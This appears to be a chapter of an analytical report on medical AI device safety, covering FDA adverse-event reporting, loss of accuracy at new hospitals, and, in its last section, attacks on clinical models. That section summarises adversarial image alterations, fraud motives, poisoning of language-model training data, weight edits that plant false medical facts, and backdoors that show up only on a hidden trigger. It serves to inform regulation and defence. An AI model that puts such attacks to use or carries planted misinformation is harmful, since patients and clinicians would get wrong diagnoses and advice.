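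About 91% of the 943 reports are coded as malfunctions, compared with 77% of reports on devices without AI. Two are coded as deaths, and both concern the glucose monitor. In one, a woman told the company that her husband had died, but the device turned out not to be involved. In the other, the patient had many health problems and nothing suggested that the device contributed to the death.

An injury report about HeartFlow's software has a similar flaw. In January 2019 the analysis wrongly gave a patient a negative result. After the patient developed severe chest pain, doctors discovered the error and arranged an urgent heart procedure. HeartFlow investigated and blamed a mistake by one of its analysts, not the software. A researcher would be wrong to count this as an algorithm failure, though the distinction hardly matters to the patient, because the product as sold included the analyst's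 work.

Many reports also lack basic facts.

| Missing information | AI-enabled devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The missing location makes robustness especially hard to study because researchers can't check whether failures cluster in intensive care units, small clinics or patients' homes.

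Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, tried to identify which of 429 reports involved AI problems. They found that 108 (25%) were possibly related to AI and another 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, in which 16% of reports described actual harm and 4% described near misses. Babic and colleagues note that earlier research also linked errors in using the devices to a particularly high risk of harm.

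Hardian Health, which sells regulatory advice, lists 244 stand-alone AI devices, in ten categories, that it says have never had an adverse-event report or a recall. They include 83 triage programs, much like the hypothetical X-ray device, and 32 that look for signs of cancer. The list isn't quite right, because Babic and colleagues' data contain two reports for the triage category, one coded as an injury. But even a handful of reports would be implausibly few for so many devices.

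If a hospital group takes 200,000 chest X-rays a year and 1 patient in 100 has a collapsed lung, a device with 90% sensitivity will miss about 200 cases annually while working as its label describes. Radiologists will catch many of these misses, and most will never harm anyone, but some probably will. The absence of any reported harm for a whole category of devices therefore suggests that people aren't reporting it.

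### Failures that do not fit the form

Better reporting by hospitals would solve only part of the problem, because each report describes one event, and several important AI failures are visible only across many patients.

Suppose the hospital group buys new scanners and the X-ray device's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. It now misses 400 collapsed lungs a year instead of 200. Nobody can tell which 200 the new scanners caused, because each miss looks like those that happened before. The failure shows in the miss rate, which an adverse-event report has no field for.

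Babic and colleagues make the same point with the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease. If one patient turns out to be healthy, the prediction may still be sound, because it allowed for a 20% chance of that. If the device gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 are ill, something is wrong, but no individual case proves it.

Errors that affect one group of patients are also hard to detect from individual adverse-event reports. To show that a device works worse for women, someone needs to know how many women and men it assessed and how many in each group it got wrong. Babic and colleagues also describe instability, where two patients who are alike in every medically relevant way get different results. Finding it requires comparing at least two patients, but each report form covers only one.

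A tool can also fail by being useless. If emergency doctors find a triage program unhelpful, they may ignore it, and the FDA will not hear about it because nobody was hurt and the program did not malfunction in the legal sense.

An adverse-event report could in principle record deliberate manipulation, since a single attack is a single event. But a hospital would probably mistake the attack for an ordinary error and report a wrong output or a software problem, if it reported anything. None of the 20 problem categories for which Ren and colleagues give figures is specific to attacks.

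None of these studies describes an adversarial attack on a device's model, and Lin and colleagues list no attack among the recall reasons for their 40 devices. This is weak evidence that attacks don't happen.

### The TruDi case

The dispute over the TruDi Navigation System shows that a rise in reports can establish little on its own. Surgeons use TruDi to track their instruments during sinus operations. In 2021 Acclarent, then owned by Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system, which had been on sale for about three years. Reuters found that the FDA had received eight reports before that, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury, and at least 100 afterwards.

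The reports Reuters reviewed describe injuries to 10 or more patients over about four years, ending in November 2025. In most of these cases, the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments inside the patient's head. One patient reportedly leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, and in another case the surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery. Both have sued in Texas, and one argues that the product was "arguably safer" before the company added AI.

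Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use during an operation where something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal link between any injury and the system or its AI. Acclarent has denied the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed the product. Reuters could not verify the patients' claims, and the FDA warns that its reports can't be used alone to assign blame.

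Reports rose from fewer than three a year (eight in about three years) to 25 a year (100 in about four years), roughly a ninefold increase. Whether the risk to each patient also rose depends on the number of operations, which MAUDE doesn't contain, so the operation counts here are invented. Suppose surgeons used TruDi in 10,000 operations before the change, a rate of 0.8 reports per 1,000 operations. If they used it in 100,000 afterwards, the rate would be almost unchanged at 1 per 1,000. If they used it in only 20,000, the rate would be 5 per 1,000, about six times as high.

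Even the real numbers would not settle whether AI was to blame. An investigator would also need to know:

- how many operations used the AI functions, and which software version was running in each reported case;
- whether reports about similar navigation systems without AI rose over the same years;
- how many of the 100 reports describe the same incident twice;
- whether surgeons had begun to use the system for more difficult operations, or had simply become more willing to report problems.

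It also matters which part of the system failed. Acclarent says the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. Most of the injury reports concern the position of the instruments, which a navigation system has to track with or without AI. The cause could be the model, a fault elsewhere in the new software, the tracking equipment, or the way the surgical team set it up. The two strokes do little to distinguish these explanations because, according to the lawsuits, the same surgeon performed both operations.

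So the reports justify an investigation, but they don't show that AI injured these patients. They also suggest a simple premarket test for similar products. When a maker adds AI to a device that is already in use, it could run the old and new versions on the same anatomical models and report how far each one misplaces the instruments. Regulators would then at least know whether the update had made the device less accurate under test conditions. Device-regulation researcher Alexander Everhart told Reuters that makers usually satisfy the FDA's rules by citing an earlier device without AI. That makes this comparison a natural one to request.

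### How far the totals can be trusted

Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 involving products on the FDA's AI list, which omits some AI-enabled devices. At least 115 of the reports, about 8%, mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. Some of the others may also involve AI, because a report can describe a monitor missing an abnormal heartbeat without giving the cause. Conversely, a report that mentions software may concern a frozen screen rather than the AI.

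At least 16 adverse-event reports claimed that Medtronic's implantable heart monitors, which use AI to reduce false alerts, had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. None mentioned an injury. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal event. It attributed some of the others to how the data were displayed and told the FDA that some involved "user confusion". The company declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each case, so outsiders can't tell how many events the monitors missed.

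The number of reports may also differ from the number of events. The FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident, while makers of eligible devices can cover a group of similar malfunctions in one summary report. About 61% of the devices in Ren and colleagues' sample were eligible for summary reporting.

MAUDE can show that a type of failure has been alleged and sometimes, after an investigation, that it happened. This helps in listing hazards to test. But a regulator can't use the database to calculate how often a device fails, rank products by safety, or show that a product with few or no reports is safe. Sebin and Karaman Sebin similarly conclude that the reports provide evidence that AI-enabled devices can be involved in harm, but lack figures on use and rarely separate the AI from the hardware, data and people around it.

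The reports therefore can't settle whether premarket evidence requirements should be stricter or lighter. They don't prove that AI-enabled devices are unusually dangerous, and their small number doesn't prove that existing requirements are enough.

### Changes to the reporting system

The FDA has mostly changed how it publishes reports rather than what they contain. In 2019 it closed a programme that had kept many device-failure reports out of public view, and released millions of reports dating back to 1999, according to Citeline's *FDA Ends Summary Reporting Program, Releases 20 Years Of Adverse Events*.

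In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform meant to replace separate databases for drugs, vaccines, devices and other products. It planned to move MAUDE's device reports there by the end of May and to publish new ones in real time instead of quarterly. The FDA also expects the platform to improve the data's quality and consistency. In August, The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) still described MAUDE as a database updated monthly, so it's unclear whether the device reports moved on schedule.

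Faster publication could help researchers notice clusters of similar complaints sooner. But it won't reveal where an event took place if the reporter left that out, or how many patients used the device without trouble. Some information may even become less detailed. The FDA will stop supporting certain country codes and event codes in electronic device reports, according to *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a note to companies from the law firm Morgan Lewis.

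Babic and colleagues have proposed larger changes. They want makers to report every quarter if they have significantly updated the training data or if the conditions of use have changed substantially. The reports would also cover performance in different groups of patients and checks for instability, including attempts to find inputs that fool the model. They also want independent investigators to examine deaths and serious injuries before anyone files a report, so that the database excludes deaths unrelated to the device.

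The quarterly reports would address the main weakness of MAUDE by describing a device's performance across many patients. But makers can report only what they know. A hospital may replace its scanners without telling them, as Babic and colleagues acknowledge, and a maker that never sees the final diagnoses can't calculate how many cases its device missed. Independent investigations would improve the record of serious harm, though waiting for the results could delay warnings to other hospitals. The investigators could avoid this delay by adding their findings to a report the maker had already filed.

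Hardian Health's suggestions are cheaper. It recommends that each product include a one-click button for reporting problems, connected directly to the FDA's forms. It also wants the agency to consider requiring periodic safety reports, as the EU does. A button would probably produce many more reports, including trivial ones, so the totals would rise even if the devices were no worse. If the software also attached its version number, the scanner type and the number of images it had processed that month, the FDA would have some of the information missing in the TruDi case.

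Regulators could also combine their records. Ren and colleagues searched the safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries and found notices for 25 AI-enabled devices that had no matching report in MAUDE. Seven of those devices were recalled in the United States. A shared database would let an American hospital see a warning that the manufacturer had already given to a European one. Someone would still have to notice the fault, and noticing a gradual loss of accuracy requires measuring performance instead of waiting for complaints.

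## How far performance falls in new hospitals and over time

Researchers can measure a loss of accuracy by running a product at a new hospital and checking its answers. Their results range from no visible loss to a sepsis warning tool that missed two-thirds of the patients it was supposed to find. The causes also vary, and while a maker can calculate the effect of some changes without further testing, it will discover others only by testing the product somewhere else.

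### Why the same model does worse elsewhere

A model's inputs often change when it is used in a new hospital. *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry* reports on a model that detects prostate cancer in scanned biopsies. The model's specificity was 93% on new patients from the laboratory that supplied its training data, and 96% and 83% at two outside laboratories with their own scanners. Each of these laboratories contributed fewer than 70 cancer-free samples, so chance could explain some of the difference. Still, the results give no reason to assume that a new scanner always makes a model worse.

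*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of six studies, describes a larger drop in performance when the patients changed. One model's specificity fell from 94% in its internal test to 70% on older trauma patients, possibly because their anatomy or scan quality differed. Its sensitivity barely changed, so a maker that reported only sensitivity would have missed the problem.

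Disease frequency also differs between hospitals, and it changes the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct. The formula is

sensitivity × prevalence ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)),

where prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease. Suppose the hypothetical X-ray device keeps its 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity but moves from a hospital where 10% of patients have a collapsed lung to one where 2% do.

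| Per 1,000 patients | 10% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a collapsed lung | 100 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 90 | 18 |
| False flags | 90 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 15.5% |

A hospital that knows its own prevalence can calculate this loss before it buys the device. It is harder to predict whether sensitivity and specificity will stay the same, because a hospital where the disease is rare may also see milder cases, which are harder to detect.

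A model's measured performance also depends on how the disease is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, studied the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They ran it in shadow deployment at the nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham group and scored the same predictions, covering 198,494 hospital visits, against three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.85 under a definition designed for public health surveillance, 0.89 under the one used to train the model, and 0.94 under one based on US hospital quality reporting. The number of visits counted as sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition.

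Finally, a model may have learned a shortcut, like the rulers beside the melanomas. Doctors treat many collapsed lungs by inserting a tube into the chest, and the tube can be easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, warn that a model may learn to look for the tube. In an emergency department, it could then miss untreated patients. Testing at another hospital might not expose this mistake, because hospitals everywhere use chest tubes. The maker would have to test the model specifically on patients who have not yet been treated.

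*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) divides these changes into what machine learning researchers call covariate, label, conditional and concept shift. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs. Label shift usually means a change in how common the disease is. In conditional shift, the same disease looks different. In concept shift, the same image should now get a different answer, for instance because doctors have redefined the disease.

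### Two early cases

In 2018, Zech and colleagues studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. They trained a neural network to find pneumonia using pooled images from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals but 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

The network had never been as good at finding pneumonia as 0.931 suggests, so the drop in Indiana overstates how much accuracy it lost there. On each training hospital's patients separately, its AUROC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. The pooled figure was higher because 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, would have produced an AUROC of 0.861. A second network could identify which of the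 two hospitals an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, partly from metal markers that technicians place beside the patient.

Zech and colleagues checked this explanation by changing the mix of patients in the training data. When 5% of the training images from each hospital showed pneumonia, the model's AUROC was 0.739 on the training hospitals' patients and 0.732 in Indiana. When the share was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals' patients but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana data contained 39 cases of pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise, but the pattern is clear. A maker that pools patients from several hospitals in one test can get a better score from a worse model, and a regulator can detect this by asking for each hospital's result separately.

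Researchers have since tried to train models that ignore such cues. Abdelsamea and colleagues reviewed more than 82 studies of one family of methods and concluded that researchers have largely not verified whether these models recover real causes or just more stable correlations. A maker therefore can't cite its training method as proof that a device will work elsewhere.

The other case is the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals were already using when University of Michigan researchers published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* in 2021. In 38,455 hospital stays, its AUROC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert for nearly one in five patients, and only 12% of those alerts were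 correct. Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

Much of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and had dated its onset from the moment clinicians intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and ignored scores that came after clinicians had acted. A model whose score rises once a doctor orders antibiotics may look accurate, but the doctor learns nothing new from it. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition wasn't clinically meaningful. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs at other hospitals ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

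Epic released a redesigned sepsis model in 2022 that hospitals can fine-tune on their own patients' records. According to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, but more than 100 organisations still used the original. Publishing a poor external result for the original evidently did not persuade all hospitals to stop using it.

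### The new sepsis model at four health systems

Wong and colleagues tested the redesigned model prospectively on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had fine-tuned it first. To compare results across the health systems, the team set the cut-off at each one to give a sensitivity of 60%.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
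| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off score, out of 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Epic's own tests at three sites had given AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86, so performance did not fall on average. The new model also beat the old one at every site. But the right cut-off varied greatly between sites. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and the AUROC would not have shown this.

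The differences in positive predictive value reflect specificity as well as prevalence. Michigan's rate of sepsis was more than twice MetroHealth's, which should have made its alerts more reliable, but its positive predictive value was lower because its specificity was lower.

The last row of the table matters because Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available. The team therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. If Michigan's excluded cases count as missed, the model's sensitivity there falls from 60% to about 42%. A maker could hardly predict the lower figure from accuracy tests alone, because it depends on how quickly a hospital's laboratory works.

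Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at finding sepsis that begins before patients reach hospital than sepsis that develops on the wards. The mix of visits probably affects the AUROC too. In the Mass General Brigham study, the AUROC was 0.89 overall, 0.92 for emergency patients who went home, and 0.75 for those admitted from the emergency department. The same model can therefore have a higher AUROC at a hospital with many short emergency visits. The median visit lasted about five hours at Emory and MetroHealth, which had the two highest AUROCs, and about a day or longer in Michigan and Oregon.

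The way researchers count alerts can affect measured accuracy as much as the choice of hospital does. The sepsis model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. When researchers counted by patient, 13% to 26% of alerts were correct, but when they counted each score separately, only 2% to 4% of scores above the cut-off were followed by sepsis within four hours.

Wong and colleagues don't mention FDA clearance for the model, so stricter premarket requirements may not cover it.

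### Brain scans and eye screening

Commercial products that look for bleeding in the brain are less accurate in real-world use than in benchmark tests, according to *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis. Their sensitivity was 7.7 percentage points lower, a relative fall of 8.1%. These figures imply a drop from about 95% to 87%, which means missing about 13 bleeds in every 100 instead of 5. For epidural bleeds, which collect between the skull and the brain's outer covering, sensitivity fell by 13.4 points. Specificity fell by only about 3%.

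A meta-analysis combines different studies, so some of this gap may come from differences in the products and patients studied. Direct comparisons are still scarce. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, ran three products on 4,027 head scans from one Swedish hospital and wrote that independent clinical validation "remains limited".

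Results from eye screening are more varied. Several products screen photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. In 2018, one of these, IDx-DR, became the first autonomous system with FDA authorisation. Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, tested IDx-DR on 1,716 patients at a German diabetes centre, where staff took the photographs without drops to widen the pupil.

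Among patients whose images IDx-DR could analyse, its sensitivity for disease beyond the mild stage was 90%. But it gave no result for a third of all patients, because staff couldn't take the required photographs or the quality was too low. With those patients counted as missed, sensitivity was 53%. In practice a clinic would refer patients without a result to an ophthalmologist. Screening would then have missed only two patients with severe disease, but it would have referred 900 people, more than half of everyone screened.

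Poschkamp and colleagues also ran RetCAD, a product available in the EU, on the same photographs. It ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.92, but the maker's cut-off didn't suit this clinic and gave a sensitivity of only 70%. Lowering the cut-off raised sensitivity to 94% but reduced specificity from 94% to 69%. The team chose and tested the new cut-off on the same patients, so it would probably do a little worse on new ones. The photographs were also part of the problem, since an ophthalmologist using only them detected just 78% of the cases.

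Other retinal products have done well on data their makers didn't use to develop them. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), Rudnicka and colleagues evaluated several systems in England's national screening programme and found high sensitivity for medium- and high-risk disease and similar performance across groups of patients. In Digital Health's *The case for scaling AI in screening for disease*, the study's leader reported 96% to 99% accuracy for sight-threatening disease on more than a million images.

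*Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports three prospective studies of the product AEYE-DS. Sensitivity was 92% or 93% in all three and specificity ranged from 89% to 94%, even though two of the studies used a handheld camera. The confidence intervals for sensitivity in the handheld studies extend down to about 80%, so a moderate loss is still possible. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Real-Life Advantages of the MONA.health Artificial Intelligence Software* reports 100% sensitivity for disease that needed referral and 99.8% specificity.

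### What separates the good results from the bad

Image quality explains much of the contrast between the retinal studies. In the first AEYE-DS study, staff used drops to widen the pupils of about 12% of patients, and the software could analyse 99% of participants. In the German study, nobody received drops, and IDx-DR could analyse only 67%. The products, cameras and patients also differed, so the drops may not account for the whole gap. In the MONA.health study, one experienced nurse took every photograph, so its near-perfect result is a poor guide to performance in clinics where several staff share the task.

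RetCAD and the new Epic model both ranked patients fairly well in new places, but a single cut-off would have worked badly in some of them. If the software gives a score, a hospital can change the cut-off without changing the model. IDx-DR reports only a disease category, so a clinic can't adjust the cut-off.

Performance also depends on the patients. The weaker results come from older trauma patients, people who developed sepsis during long hospital stays, and brain scans from unselected emergency patients. Screening programmes mostly see people well enough to attend an appointment and sit in front of a camera. Makers can foresee this difference, so a regulator could ask them to test on the hardest group named in the intended use.

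### Changes at the same hospital

Drift can reduce accuracy too. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a model that the US Veterans Health Administration deployed nationally. The model's positive predictive value fell over time and its false alarms increased. A long-term study of a model that predicts kidney injury found that drift was uneven and that updating the model improved its performance.

A model's performance can hold steady, at least over short periods. Dutta and colleagues calculated the sepsis model's AUROC for each week from mid-March to the end of August 2024 and found no decline. But those months leave out almost all of winter, when respiratory infections can change the mix of patients.

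Using a model can change the data too. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, which makes the alert look correct. The team found that recorded sepsis rates had not changed after the new model was introduced. This is only partly reassuring, because all four health systems had already been using alerts from the old model, which could have had the same effect.

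Manufacturers also change their products, so an external test of one version may provide little evidence of how the next will perform. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had received software updates.

### What clearance summaries disclose

Hospitals often have little information for judging whether a device suits their patients. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the public FDA documents for the same 903 devices as the recall study by Ren and colleagues. The table shows what the documents disclosed about the 505 devices with a reported clinical study.

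| Information about the study | Devices | Share of the 505 | Share of all 903 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study design | 246 | 49% | 27% |
| Sensitivity | 183 | 36% | 20% |
| Specificity | 176 | 35% | 19% |
| Results or data by sex | 145 | 29% | 16% |
| Results or data by age | 117 | 23% | 13% |
| AUROC | 82 | 16% | 9% |

A hospital can't look up the sensitivity of four in five devices, let alone compare it between sites. Some devices had a high AUROC but very low sensitivity or specificity, which is another reason to ask for results at the cut-off users will see.

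Manufacturers may have given the FDA more than these documents contain. Li and colleagues found that summaries now mention multi-site testing more often, but a summary can mention several sites without reporting how the device performed at each one.

Newer reviews have similar findings. According to *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, high-quality clinical trials supported only 3.2% of 1,016 FDA-authorised devices. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, which reviews published research on medical AI more broadly, found external or multicentre validation in just 5.5% of its main set of studies.

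Windecker and colleagues note that Europe has no dedicated public list of AI-enabled devices. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*, another review, reports that makers mostly validate their devices on data that resemble the training data.

### Whether every device should need external validation

Performance falls often enough that regulators shouldn't assume a score from internal testing will hold elsewhere. In all six studies in the radiology review, external results were worse than internal ones, though one model's accuracy fell only from 92.3% to 91.1%. The retinal studies show that some products keep working well. Nobody knows what share of marketed devices has a serious loss of performance, because researchers have tested few of them and didn't pick them at random.

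Makers can predict part of the loss in performance from their own data. They can calculate the effect of prevalence, split a pooled score by hospital, and count the patients whose images the software rejects. They can't calculate from those data how the model will respond to an unfamiliar scanner or population. Stress tests that imitate such changes may help, but testing on images from other hospitals also covers differences that nobody thought to imitate. Stored images are often enough for this testing, so it costs far less than a prospective study.

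External validation is much less reliable for predicting performance at one particular hospital. Suppose a maker treats the four health systems in the sepsis study as a random sample. Their average AUROC is 0.87, with a standard deviation of 0.046. The usual 95% range for a fifth system is 0.87 ± 3.18 × 0.046 × √(1 + 1/4), which runs from about 0.71 to the maximum of 1. With ten systems and the same average and spread, the range would still be about 0.76 to 0.98. It stays wide because testing at more sites improves the estimate of how much hospitals differ without reducing those differences.

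A general requirement is still justified, because an inexpensive test can expose an inflated score before hospitals rely on it. To make the test informative, makers should report each hospital's results separately, fix the cut-off beforehand, count every patient the device couldn't assess, and state how they defined the disease. Otherwise, the pneumonia network could have passed on its pooled score, and IDx-DR's result in Germany would be reported as 90% with no mention of the third of patients it couldn't assess.

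The requirement should take a different form for models that each hospital retrains. Wong and colleagues couldn't say how well the sepsis model works without fine-tuning, because all four health systems had fine-tuned it. A maker's external test of such a model would cover a version that many hospitals never use. Regulators would need to require a test of the retrained model at each hospital, on patients who weren't in its training data, before its alerts reach clinicians.

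## Whether attacks on clinical AI are realistic

External validation tests how well a device works at unfamiliar hospitals, but not whether it withstands deliberate attacks. Researchers have repeatedly fooled medical models on purpose, sometimes in more than 90% of attempts. Most assumed access that a real attacker would first have to obtain, so regulators can't use these success rates alone to decide which devices need an attack test.

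### Five possible attackers

| Attacker | Access needed | Motive | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent biller | Images or records that the clinic itself sends to an insurer | Payment for unnecessary or more expensive procedures | Needless operations and higher costs |
| Patient seeking a prescription | An ordinary conversation with the product | Drugs to use or sell | Overdose or addiction |
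| Criminal inside a hospital network | A staff login or software flaw, then control of data on its way to the model | Ransom, or disruption on behalf of a state | Wrong diagnoses, perhaps for many patients at once |
| Supplier of poisoned training data | A web page, dataset or model that a developer later uses | Sabotage, or promotion of a product | Errors wherever hospitals use the model |
| Author of hidden instructions | A document, image or web page that a language model will read | Commercial gain, fraud or sabotage | A wrong summary or recommendation |

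The biller and the patient can attack a clinical model without breaking into any computer system. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Chung and colleagues, 2018) describes a Florida dermatologist who went to prison for 22 years after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. It suggests that insurers might one day require a model to confirm from a photograph that surgery is necessary. A dishonest dermatologist could then alter the photographs before submitting them, choosing borderline cases on which honest experts disagree. An insurer could alter mildly abnormal images to avoid paying, and a drug company could alter scans to make tumours seem to shrink in a trial.

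Criminals already break into hospital networks regularly. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (Rahi, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) covers 44 hacking groups, malware families and campaigns that targeted health care between 2017 and 2024. Twelve of them used genuine logins, which make an intruder hard to tell from staff. The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, a US company that processes medical claims, affected 192.7 million people and cost $2.4 billion.

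Medical images are an exposed part of these networks. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) reports that imaging systems have had the most security issues of all connected medical devices. AI may also make break-ins easier. Google said its Gemini 4 Argon model had found a critical flaw in hospital software used worldwide (Bruce, 2026, *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software*).

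Rahi and colleagues argue that the same intruders can reach clinical AI with techniques they already use. They base this on matching a catalogue of ordinary hacking techniques with a catalogue of attacks on AI, and they inferred many of the matches themselves. The matches are good evidence that intruders could reach a model, but not that any have tried to manipulate one.

### Altered images

Finlayson and colleagues gave the first detailed account of adversarial attacks in medicine, and a 2019 article in *Science* brought their argument to a wider audience. They built one model each for detecting diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and melanoma, then altered the test images to push every prediction towards the wrong answer.

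In some tests, the attacker had full access to the target model. In others, the attacker had no access and instead trained a separate model of the same design, found image changes that fooled it, and tried the altered images on the target. The tests also included visible patches that cover part of the image.

| Accuracy | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
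| Faint changes, full access to the model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Faint changes, no access to the model | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Specially designed patch, no access to the model | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch cut from an ordinary medical image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The last row shows that the patches do not succeed simply by covering part of the image. The same specially designed patch also works on many images, so someone could attach it to a camera lens without touching the stored file.

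These results were worse than random guessing, but they describe an extreme case. The team attacked its own models, which were trained on public data, and even the attacker without access to the target model knew its design. The team also altered every image. A fraudster would alter only a few, which would barely change the device's average accuracy, so routine monitoring would probably miss the attack.

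Researchers have made similar attacks on pathology models, including the kidney cancer model that Tamponi and colleagues use as an example. Such attacks also work on data other than images. Liu (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, altered answers to a health survey while keeping them medically plausible, and changed the model's prediction in 33% to 65% of cases, depending on the attack method. Liu assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the model, but a patient who wants a particular result can lie on the form, and may need only a rough idea of which answers matter.

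Attackers can also change what a medical image shows. *Jekyll* (2021) examines how fraudsters could alter scans using models that generate realistic images. A convincing fake tumour could mislead a radiologist as well as a program, so making the program resistant to faint pixel changes would not solve the problem. The hospital or insurer would need a way to check that the scan has not been altered since it left the scanner.

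### Poisoned data and shared models

Data poisoning takes place before a product exists. According to *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), an attacker needs an opening, such as access to the training data, scheduled retraining, or a developer that doesn't filter the data it collects. Developers of language models collect much of their text from the open internet, where anyone can publish.

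Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated such an attack on The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. They replaced 0.001% of the training tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes) with medical misinformation. In a collection of 100 billion tokens, that would be one million tokens, roughly the length of eight novels.

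*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that poisoning a model raised harmful answers by 4.8% but left scores on standard benchmarks unchanged. A maker could therefore run an ordinary accuracy test on a poisoned model and see nothing wrong. The paper also describes a filter that checks a model's output against a database of established medical relationships. The filter caught 92% of the unsafe output, but about 19% of what it flagged was harmless.

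Poisoning a model's training data has little effect for an attacker who wants to harm a particular hospital or sell a particular drug, and the attacker can't control who uses the model. False and outdated medical claims are also common online without any attacker, so checking a model's answers against established medical knowledge is worthwhile even if deliberate poisoning is rare.

Tampering with a finished model is more precise. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that researchers inserted false biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. They tested the method on 1,025 false facts, and the model still did well on other biomedical tasks. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* points out that clinical researchers often build on models that others have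 shared. An altered copy posted online could reach any developer who downloads it without checking its source.

Attack testing before release is a weak safeguard against poisoned models. They can look just like sound ones under standard tests, according to *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, and some misbehave only when they receive a trigger the attacker chose. Testers who don't know the trigger could try thousands of inputs without finding it. A regulator would learn more from a record of where the maker obtained its model and data, and proof that nobody has changed them since.

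### Instructions hidden in text and images

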